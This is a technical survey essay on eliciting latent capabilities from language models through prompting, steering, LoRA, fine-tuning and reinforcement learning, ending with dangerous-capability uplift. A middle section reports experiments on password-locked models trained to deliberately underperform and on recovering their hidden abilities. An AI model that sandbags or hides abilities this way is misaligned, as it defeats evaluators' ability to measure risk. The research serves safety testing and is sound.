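The weights and the prompt do not change. If $\alpha$ is too small, the output does not visibly change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. The same vector is added at every token, whatever the question. That may be enough to change the language or tone of a text, but it seems less likely to help much with a computer program, where every line needs something different. *ELICIT* has had more success with vectors that represent what a model picks up from worked examples in its prompt. It stores these vectors and reuses them on later questions. The paper reports better performance across several tasks and model designs without further training.

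The remaining methods change the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds an adapter, the product of two thin trainable matrices $A$ and $B$, so that $W' = W + AB$. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries, but the thinnest possible $A$ and $B$ have only 8,192 in total. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and can store far more information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that a model can store 3.95 bits per parameter this way, so a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 3.5 gigabytes, more than enough for a shelf of textbooks.

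Reinforcement learning can fall almost anywhere in this order. In the simplest case, the model trains on its own attempts, and only the rewards come from outside. But training can also include search, which can preserve promising partial solutions that the model would have abandoned, or tools, which can supply information the model lacked, such as a compiler's error message or a web page.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* names two common approaches to elicitation in safety testing. One is to prompt a version of the model that doesn't refuse, often with supporting software. The other is to fine-tune a model on the task of interest.

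### What a model can reach within a budget

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, a position paper without experiments, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the type of training doesn't determine whether a capability is elicited or taught. They reject the view that supervised fine-tuning is imitation and reinforcement learning is discovery. A supervised loss doesn't specify whether the examples are the model's own best answers or come from a stronger model, which can pass on capabilities the weaker one never had. Reinforcement learning often only makes a model do more reliably what it already did occasionally.

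Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning. Let $p_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the base model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $R(x,y)$ be the reward for that response. Training tries to raise the average reward but pays a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving the probabilities away from those of the base model. The best possible trade-off is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_0(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

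where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a base model solves a puzzle with probability 0.001, and a solution earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0. With $\beta = 1$, the factor for solutions is about 2.7, and the trained model succeeds about 0.3% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is 148 and the success rate is 13%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the success rate is 96%. This would look like a breakthrough on a benchmark, even though the base model could already produce every answer the trained model gives.

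Supervised fine-tuning fits the same formula. If the demonstrations give response $y$ the probability $p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)$, then setting

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

makes $q^*$ equal to $p_{\text{demo}}$. This breaks down when the demonstrations contain something to which the base model gives no probability at all, because the fraction is then infinite. Li and Liu take the breakdown as the natural boundary between elicitation and creation.

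Taken literally, this boundary excludes nothing, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, even the full text of an unwritten novel. Li and Liu therefore replace strict possibility with "accessible support", meaning the behaviours a model can produce in practice within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Post-training counts as elicitation if it makes those behaviours more reliable, and as creation if it adds new ones.

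The budget matters because training can strengthen only what it gets to see. The formula would lift even a response of probability $10^{-12}$ if $\beta$ were small enough. But a training run that draws a million responses will almost certainly never draw that one, so it never gets a reward. For a behaviour with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

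With $p = 0.001$ and 1,000 samples, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With 10 samples it is 1%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99%. An evaluator who draws ten samples will probably report that the model can't solve the puzzle, and one who draws ten thousand will report that it can, although both tested the same weights. A claim that a model lacks an ability is therefore incomplete without the number of samples drawn. Even then, a run of failures only puts an upper bound on the success rate. If none of 1,000 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

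Li and Liu divide post-training into four regimes, from elicitation to creation. In "demonstration-covered elicitation", the base model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling, and training makes it more consistent. Following a requested layout is a typical case. In "tail reweighting", the behaviour is rare but appears in a large enough sample, like the solution to the puzzle.

The third regime, "barrier-crossing discovery", covers results that the model can reach only through a chain of unlikely steps. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, it will write the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts. If a checker confirms each step before the model moves on, about ten tries per step are enough, or a hundred in all. A model trained on proofs found this way may then be able to write them unaided.

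In the fourth, "unsupported" regime, nothing the model generates comes near the target. For example, a base model can only guess the result of a football match played after its training ended. Rewards can't help because no response contains the information, so somebody has to supply it.

The boundary between the second and third regimes isn't entirely firm. The ten-step proof would be in the tail for someone who could draw ten billion samples. Every step also came from the model, so one could reasonably call the checked search a compute-intensive form of elicitation. Li and Liu treat search that brings new behaviours within reach as part of creation. Their choice makes practical sense because the model wouldn't have reached the proof without the checker.

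They also reply to the objection that reinforcement learning discovers strategies no person has demonstrated. They agree that it can contribute, but credit the search, the feedback from an environment or the new information that comes with it. This suggests two checks on any claim that training created an ability. The first is to sample the base model many times and look for the behaviour. The second is to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on answers selected by the same checker, since a comparison with ordinary demonstrations would not separate the effect of the reward from that of better data. Reasoning models are the most disputed case for these checks.

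Li and Liu describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept and don't offer a single way to measure it. Anyone who applies it has to decide which samples count as the same behaviour, how to recognise success and when to stop looking.

### Counting the bits that training adds

A second approach looks at the training run. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model absorbs from its training examples that also helps it on new ones. They go through the examples in order and record the model's loss on each one before the model trains on it. Then they subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

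$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$, measured just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. Both are in bits if the logarithms are base 2. The sum is a description length like the one Voita and Titov used for probes, except that here the language model is trained instead of a probe.

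A model that guesses uniformly on a four-choice question gives the right answer a probability of 1/4, which is a loss of 2 bits. In the first invented case, the model trains on 100 such questions. Its loss is 2 bits on the first question and 0.2 bits on each of the other 99, because one example was enough to show what the task was. Its final loss on new questions is also 0.2 bits. The training losses add up to $2 + 99 \times 0.2 = 21.8$ bits, and subtracting $100 \times 0.2 = 20$ bits leaves an EDL of 1.8 bits.

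In the second case, the loss falls evenly from 2 bits to 0.2 over 1,000 questions. The average loss is 1.1 bits, for a total of 1,100 bits. Subtracting $1{,}000 \times 0.2 = 200$ leaves about 900 bits. Both models end up equally good, so their test scores wouldn't show that one absorbed 500 times as much information as the other.

The difference also shows in how EDL changes with the amount of data. If the training stops earlier or goes on longer at a loss of 0.2, the two cases give these figures:

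| Questions used in training | First case: total EDL (bits) | Per question | Second case: total EDL (bits) | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.018 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 0.0036 | 225 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.0018 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 0.0009 | 900 | 0.45 |

Donoway and colleagues expect the figure per question only to fall when a capability is elicited, because the model has nothing left to absorb after the first example. When a capability is taught, they expect the figure to rise while the model is still learning and fall once it has finished.

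One of their simplified models shows why teaching should produce a rise. Suppose a model has to learn the 100 words of an invented language, and each example shows one word at random. An early example helps with only 1% of future questions, so a model trained on only a few still performs poorly and the EDL is low. As the model sees more of the words, what it has learned applies to more of the test. EDL per example peaks after about 179 examples, well before the model has seen every word at least once, which takes 519 examples on average.

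EDL does not count memorisation, as training on random answers shows. If the answer key to a set of four-choice questions is random, a model can memorise all of it and still do no better on new questions. The model's loss is 2 bits on each training question when it first sees it, and its final test loss is also 2 bits, so EDL is zero. EDL can even be negative when training has made a model worse at new examples.

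However, EDL depends on how the model is trained. Suppose the model in the first case trained at a lower learning rate, so that its loss fell evenly over 20 questions instead of after one. EDL would then be about 18 bits, ten times as much, for the same ability in the same base model. Donoway and colleagues accept this dependence as real, since some training methods extract information more efficiently, but they advise using the same method throughout any comparison. They have worked out the theory only for supervised fine-tuning. EDL also can't show whether better predictions came from understanding a subject or from picking up a superficial regularity.

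### Experiments with hidden abilities

To test an elicitation method properly, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024 by fine-tuning them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek to write code as bad as Pythia-1B's unless the prompt contained the password. They did the same for mathematics, for finding faults in code, and for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Then they tried to recover the good answers without the password.

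On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, but MMLU took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full worked answer gives the model more information than MMLU's single letter and is harder to memorise. Training on some kinds of problem also unlocked others, including abilities locked with a different password. When the demonstrations were often wrong, adding more didn't restore full performance. Reinforcement learning could recover most of the hidden performance from these demonstrations, provided they weren't too poor and a grader could recognise good answers.

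Greenblatt and colleagues found broadly similar results on a toy task with models that had the lock from the start of their training, so a lock added by fine-tuning may not be much easier to remove than whatever keeps an ability hidden in an ordinary model. The kind of lock does matter, though. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made one that was harder to remove by using circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's activations on selected inputs, and then compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning.

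On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both the ordinary password-locked models and the circuit-broken ones, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques seemed to help, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it. The poor result for steering doesn't contradict *ELICIT*, whose models weren't trained to hide anything. But it does mean that a failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, much weaker than a failed attempt at fine-tuning with good demonstrations.

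### How few parameters are enough

Another line of experiments limits how many parameters training can change. Changing only a few can add only a little information, so whatever the model does afterwards must rest mostly on what it had before. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained small, randomly chosen sets of a model's parameters and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve across tasks, model sizes and model families.

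A hundred parameters stored as 16-bit numbers take up 200 bytes, about two lines of text. That is enough to indicate which of its abilities a model should use, but too little to teach it a subject. The parameter counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might need fewer. However, "up to half" describes the best cases. Where a tiny update closes only a small part of the gap, closing the rest could require new learning, or could depend on existing abilities that are harder to elicit.

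Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained even fewer parameters. In their adapter, each trainable number controls the strength of a fixed random change to the model's weights, and many layers can share the same numbers. With 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached 83%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

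They attribute the difference to what the model must absorb under each method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to predict every token of a worked solution, with no signal to separate the features that matter from one writer's habits. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, and a right-or-wrong reward adds at most one bit per attempt. Four attempts per problem provide at most four bits, but these bear directly on whether the answer is right.

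The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two baselines for the untrained model. The text reports 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. The results table reports 88.2%, a figure taken from another team's paper, which makes the gain only 3 or 4 points. Across six benchmarks, most of them harder and so with more room for improvement, training 196 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 53.2%, while full fine-tuning reached 55.2%. Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Since the model was instruction-tuned, the experiment can't show how much of the ability was already in the base model.

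*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) replaces step-by-step training with random sampling. Gan and Isola made thousands of variants of a model by adding small random numbers to all its weights, scored each variant on a set of training problems, and answered new problems by a vote among the best ones. With 5,000 variants and a vote among the best 50, this mostly matched or beat standard training methods that used the same amount of computation. The random numbers are drawn without using any information about the task, so the training problems determine only which variants are chosen. Choosing 50 variants out of 5,000 conveys at most about 400 bits of information, and choosing a single best one conveys at most about 12.

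The share of random weight changes that improved a model's score grew with the model's size. Most of the successful variants got better at some tasks and worse at others. Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that continues simple curves. After the network was pretrained on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, some random changes made it continue a straight line correctly. Without pretraining, none of the 1,000 changes they tried came close. In this toy case, at least, varied pretraining allowed random changes to produce useful behaviours.

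These studies limit what can go into the weights. *Bits That Count* (2026) uses EDL to measure how much information training adds to them, on tasks ranging from arithmetic and reading comprehension to science questions and multi-step reasoning. It finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

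Most of this evidence is circular, because researchers classify a task as elicited when it needed few bits and then report that elicitation needs few bits. Donoway and colleagues preview an experiment that avoids this problem by controlling what the model knows. They taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, in one notation, and then measured the training on a related target task. A task that had behaved like teaching now behaved like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts.

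Donoway and colleagues estimate how much a small adapter can hold before it falls behind full fine-tuning: roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. By these figures, the 1.8 bits of the first invented case would need an adapter of 18 to 180 parameters, and the 900 bits of the second would need one of up to 900. These thresholds are empirical, and why an adapter should hold so much less per parameter in elicitation than in teaching remains an open question. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* reports 3.95 bits per parameter, but that figure measures memorised content, which EDL leaves out.

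### Cases that test the definitions

Many benchmark gains come from learning how to present an answer. Suppose a base model works out a sum correctly but gives the result in the middle of a paragraph, while the grader accepts only a line of the form "The answer is 14". After five examples, the score might jump from near zero to 90%. This is the first regime in Li and Liu's scheme, since the model can already add and only has to present the result consistently.

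EDL handles this less neatly because it counts every token that goes into the loss. A fixed phrase such as "The answer is" adds a lot to the loss at first and then almost nothing, which produces a burst of absorbed information early in training that is unrelated to arithmetic. On a task that also requires new learning, EDL per example may first fall, as the model finishes learning the format, and then rise as it starts learning the content. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

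Formatting also makes the experimental results harder to interpret. Gan and Isola attribute the gains from their random variants partly to better reasoning and partly to better formatting, and say the same of some standard methods they compared. Better formatting may also account for some of the improvement in PostTrainBench, where agents tripled the scores of small base models. A lenient grader that accepts the right number wherever it appears would help separate gains in reasoning from gains in formatting.

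A single example can unlock a broad skill in a model. The example can't have taught the skill, because one solved programming problem doesn't contain the knowledge needed to solve a thousand others. Donoway and colleagues attribute the effect to the model choosing among things it can already do. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". All are defensible, and one example shows which kind of answer is wanted.

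In Donoway and colleagues' mathematical version, the model starts with $m$ equally likely rules for the task, and one example rules out all but one. If only one rule in 1,000 predicts the observed answer, the model gave that answer a probability of 1/1,000, and seeing it conveys about 10 bits, even if there were only four answers to choose from. A single label can therefore convey more bits than its number of options suggests, but labels can't do so on average. Donoway and colleagues also write that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be as large as $\log m$ when the label's own entropy is small. This is wrong under the standard definition, because mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable. The error matters little for demonstrations of several hundred tokens, which can carry many bits. The entropy limit does fit the finding that password-locked models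 needed one long demonstration but hundreds of multiple-choice answers.

A capability that takes only a few bits to unlock may also have been inaccessible beforehand. Suppose a model has a copy of a recipe archive locked with a random 128-bit key, and a tool for opening it. Given the key, the model can answer questions about every recipe. The key adds only 128 bits, far less than the 900 in the example of teaching, so this would look like elicitation by bit count alone. But no feasible amount of sampling would have found the key, so by the test of accessible support the ability was out of reach until someone supplied it. If the key had been 7 bits long, the model could have tried all 128 possibilities, and the ability would have been accessible with modest sampling from the start.

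## When structure in a base model is not yet a capability

A finding about a base model's internals can be correct and still be weak evidence of what the model can be made to do. Researchers have studied this most closely in reasoning, which is harmless and easy to grade. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in post-training to write out long working before it answers. Some developers teach this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, while others use distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning. If parts of this behaviour already exist in the base model, someone who found them might hope to switch them on without this training.

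### A direction that the base model doesn't act on

Reasoning models often backtrack, dropping an approach halfway and trying another, typically after a word such as "Wait". *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) compared five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with five ordinary ones. The distilled models wrote about twice as many sentences per answer and used a larger share of them to backtrack and express doubt. Adding a steering vector for backtracking made distilled models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

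Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for this direction in a model that had not yet learned to backtrack. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B write solutions and another language model mark where the solutions backtracked. They then ran both the distilled model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, over the same texts and saved the activations at layer 10. For each model, the steering vector was the average activation 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack, minus the overall average.

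The vectors from the two models made the distilled model backtrack about equally well, but neither made the base model backtrack. Their cosine similarity was about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional activation space would nearly always score within 0.05 of zero, so the two models have largely the same direction. Ward and colleagues think that fine-tuning took a representation the base model already had and made it an input to a new mechanism.

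It's not clear what the direction represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait". It is also active through much of the text, including places where no backtrack follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that work together. They studied only one pair of models, and the distilled model wrote all the texts, including those used for the base model's vector. Perhaps the base model detects when an argument it reads is going wrong but has never learned to respond. In any case, a researcher who found this direction in Llama-3.1-8B before anyone distilled the model could not have used the direction to make it backtrack.

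### Combining a base model with a reasoning model

A single direction may not be enough to elicit a capability. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the whole difference between a base model and a reasoning model with a handful of steering vectors, using nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models came from reinforcement learning (the Open-Reasoner-Zero series) and four from distillation. The ninth, QwQ-32B, came from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning followed by reinforcement learning.

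They first sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result. They did this with a sparse autoencoder with very few features, trained on activations averaged over each sentence. Then they ran the base model over the reasoning model's solutions and noted every place where the two would have picked different next tokens. For each type of sentence, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's token at those places. A small network, trained alongside the vectors, set the strength of the push.

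To solve a new problem, both models process the text so far. If they agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to pick the type of step, the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token. The result is the share of the gap between the two original models that the hybrid recovers:

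$$R = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, its reinforcement-learned version 97.2%, and the hybrid 95.5%. The hybrid recovered 26 of the 27.7 points that separate the two models, or about 94% of the gap. On the harder MATH500, it recovered 60%. Across three mathematics benchmarks, the four reinforcement-learning pairs recovered about 76% on average, with steering on roughly 5–12% of tokens. For distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11%. That figure fits their results only if QwQ-32B counts as distilled; the four purely distilled pairs average about 8.5%.

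These averages combine gaps of very different sizes. The smallest model recovered 95% of the gap on MATH500, but reinforcement learning had created a gap of only 9 points. The 32-billion-parameter pairs allow a fairer comparison because they share a base model and their reasoning models scored similarly. Over the three benchmarks, the hybrid recovered about 68% of the gap for the reinforcement learning pair and 20% for the distilled pair, even though the distilled pair had steering on nearly a quarter of its tokens.

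Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that their vectors may instead be worse at capturing what distillation does. The pair that Ward and colleagues studied was among the distilled ones. Its hybrid recovered none of the performance gap and did slightly worse than the base model alone on two of the three benchmarks.

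### How much of the ability came from the trained model

However, part of the hybrid's ability may come from the reasoning model rather than the base model. The hybrid's vectors were trained to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens. The reasoning model also runs at every step, and its activations determine where to intervene and which vector to add.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors, applied occasionally, can't contain enough information to specify correct answers. They also removed parts of the construction in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, where the full version recovered about 77%. When they used random vectors, the hybrid did worse than the base model, so the learned directions matter. When they chose the type of step at random, recovery fell to 20–28%. But this second result also supports the objection, because it means much of the gain depends on choices made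 with the reasoning model's activations.

Each choice among the 15 types can convey up to 3.9 bits, so steering 50 tokens of a 500-token solution can convey nearly 200 bits, and the choice of where to steer adds more. A three-digit answer needs only about 10 bits. There is no sign that the hybrid passes on answers in this way, but it could still pass on important decisions even though few tokens are steered.

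In a simpler experiment, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning, using 120 problems from AIME, a hard American school competition. They had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models preferred different ones, which was about 4% of the time. The base model's score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model scored 19.3%, so replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered about 90% of the gain.

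Some of this came from the first word. The trained model tended to open with "Alright", and making the base model do the same raised its score to 13.2%. When Zhang and colleagues kept that opening and inserted the base model's own most likely token wherever the two models later disagreed, the score was 14.7%. Using the trained model's tokens there instead added another 3.7 points. In this experiment, then, the gain depended on which tokens were inserted as well as where.

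Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, avoid importing from a reasoning model. They freeze the original weights and train steering vectors by reinforcement learning on the steered model's own attempts. They add the same vectors at every token, so no mechanism is needed to decide when to steer. With one vector per layer, this method can match full fine-tuning. A single vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mostly by making the model begin its answer with "To". Just putting "To" after the prompt gained 10–11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

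This is better evidence than the hybrid that the base model already had the ability, since the only outside addition was a reward for correct answers. Part of the gain also looks rather mundane, because a model that starts with "To solve this" is probably more likely to work through the problem than one that starts with a number. But finding the vectors took a full training run with thousands of graded attempts, and nobody had identified them from the base model beforehand.

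### The same treatment at different sizes

Whether a little fine-tuning is enough to elicit a capability also depends on the model's size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. As few as 29 examples gave the 32-billion-parameter model a substantial part of the reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved only slightly or got worse, although they became better at predicting the validation text. They seem to have learned to write more like R1 without learning to solve more problems.

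The 32-billion-parameter model also improved a good deal with an adapter that had 0.03% as many trainable parameters, so the difference probably wasn't due to the larger model having more parameters to train. Twenty-nine worked solutions can't contain much mathematics, so the large model probably had most of the ability already. But all three models were instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show that the ability came from pretraining alone.

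In Venhoff and colleagues' distilled pairs, too, the hybrids recovered nothing at 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and just under 20% at 14 and 32 billion. This doesn't establish a minimum size for reasoning, because their reinforcement-learning hybrids worked even at half a billion parameters. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with little compute and large adapters clearly improved small general-purpose models on mathematics, but made Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B collapse. A small model that gains nothing from 29 examples may still respond to another method. Failing to elicit something from a small model is also weak evidence about a larger one from the same family.

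### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use abilities it already has, a base model given enough attempts should solve everything its trained version can. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$.

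An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves one problem with probability 0.10 and another with probability 0.02. Training raises the first probability to 0.90 but lowers the second to zero, eliminating the model's rare successes on that problem.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who asks each question only once, while the base model solves more problems only for someone who can check 256 answers to each and pick out the right one.

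Yue and colleagues found that the AIME problems their trained model could solve were almost a subset of those the base model could solve. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned something new from its teacher.

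When $k$ is large, a model can also get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems they checked and 5 of the 6 AIME problems. The AIME sample is tiny, but the programming results are more reassuring because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by chance.

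*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that this pattern holds for standard training, and says it arises because training can't reward a solution it never samples. The paper argues that training needs outside structure to get past this limit, and that a curriculum can provide it. Any resulting gain would be due to the curriculum as much as to the reward, and Li and Liu would probably class it as creation.

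Others reported in 2025 that much longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, finds little such expansion in 20 released models, including ProRL v2, which was trained this way. Yang splits each model's gain into three parts: finishing before the length limit, being right more often once finished, and "reach", which covers problems that the base model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of mathematics and physics problems. Where the base model already finished nearly all its answers, most of the gain came from being right more often.

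Yang also looked for the step that made the trained model's solution right where the base model's was wrong. In a random sample of physics problems that the base model sometimes solved, he found 26 such steps, and all of them appeared in the base model's other attempts. In 17 cases, the base model took the step even in its wrong solutions but didn't carry it through.

However, his strict definition of reach excludes problems that the base model never solved but sometimes ran out of space on. Counting those as unsolved raises the figure for ProRL v2 to 6.7 points. Eight attempts is also a small number. Nearly all his starting points were already reasoning models, so the study provides little evidence about what reinforcement learning adds to a raw base model.

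Even if the base model already contains all the solutions, getting them out may take more than favouring its most likely answers. Zhang and colleagues tried a sampling method that favours those answers by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power. It helped a little on MATH500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME, where more of the answers hit the length limit or fell into repetition. The length limit may therefore partly explain the AIME result.

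*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. But steering it, by adding the direction associated with the training to its activations, recovered only a small part of the gain. The paper concludes that short training mostly brings out existing ability, while longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

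On this evidence, reinforcement learning in these studies mostly turned occasional successes into dependable ones. The exceptions are small or rely on outside help. But the studies cover open models of up to 32 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics, and Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the methods in use at the time. The finding applies to these particular training runs and doesn't show what longer training with tools or a richer environment could do.

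### Stored, readable, elicitable, reliable

Much of the confusion comes from using "the model can do it" for four different states. An ability is *stored* if the weights contain what it needs, and *readable* if a probe can recover the relevant information from the activations. It is *elicitable* if the model can perform it within a stated budget of prompting, sampling, steering or light training. Accessible support measures this third state. An ability is *reliable* if the model performs it nearly every time in ordinary use.

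A model that reliably does something without outside help must have the ability stored, even if nobody has found a way to read it. A model's behaviour can also change without a matching change in its internal representations. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved a model's behaviour by changing its output probabilities, not its internal representations of arithmetic reasoning errors. A probe for those errors might therefore show little difference between a model that makes them often and one that rarely does.

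| State | Test that establishes it | Why the next state doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Bring out the ability with an addition too small to contain it, such as a few bits of training (measured by EDL) | The information may be in a form that no available probe can use, as in the locked recipe archive |
| Readable | Train a probe of a stated kind and show that it beats suitable controls on new data | The model may not act on the information, as with the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found. Hidden knowledge can also rank an answer that the model never writes |
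| Elicitable | Get correct results within a stated budget, without supplying the answers, and check the working as well as the result | The model may succeed only once in hundreds of attempts, and a user who can't check the answers won't know which one is right |
| Reliable | Measure first-attempt accuracy on new problems, with a fixed length limit and varied wording | There is no further state, but reliability on one kind of problem may not carry over to another |

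## From capability to danger, and why evaluators elicit

A model that reliably answers hard questions about biology does no harm until someone acts on the answers, and most people who tried to use them for harm would get stuck for reasons unrelated to the model. Safety researchers therefore try to measure uplift. If $p_0$ is a person's chance of completing a harmful task without the model and $p_1$ is the chance with it, uplift is either the difference $p_1 - p_0$ or the ratio $p_1/p_0$. These two measures can give very different impressions. For example, a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 triples the chance but adds only 0.2 percentage points.

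Marginal risk is the extra risk a model creates compared with the tools people already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends assessing it in every test of dangerous capabilities. Marginal risk depends on the baseline. If free models already give the same help, one more such model adds little marginal risk, even if its uplift over a search engine is large. But if the baseline is updated with every release, many small increases can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows.

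### The steps between knowledge and harm

Someone who wants to do harm has to get access to the knowledge, use it correctly, have the practical skill to carry out the work, and obtain the materials. Their chance of success is roughly

$$p = p_{\text{access}} \times p_{\text{correct use}} \times p_{\text{skill}} \times p_{\text{materials}}$$

where each factor is the chance of getting through that step after the earlier ones. Intent comes before all of these, since it determines how many people try.

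An amateur who wants to restore an antique clock might have a 0.9 chance of finding instructions, 0.4 of following them correctly, 0.1 of having steady enough hands and 0.5 of getting the parts. Multiplied together, these give a 1.8% chance of success. A model that only guarantees finding the instructions raises that to 2%. A model that instead corrects the amateur's misunderstandings, raising the chance of following the instructions correctly to 0.8, doubles the original 1.8% to 3.6%. For a trained watchmaker, whose hands are good enough with probability 0.9, the same correction raises the chance of success from 16.2% to 32.4%. Both chances double, but the watchmaker gains nine times as many percentage points.

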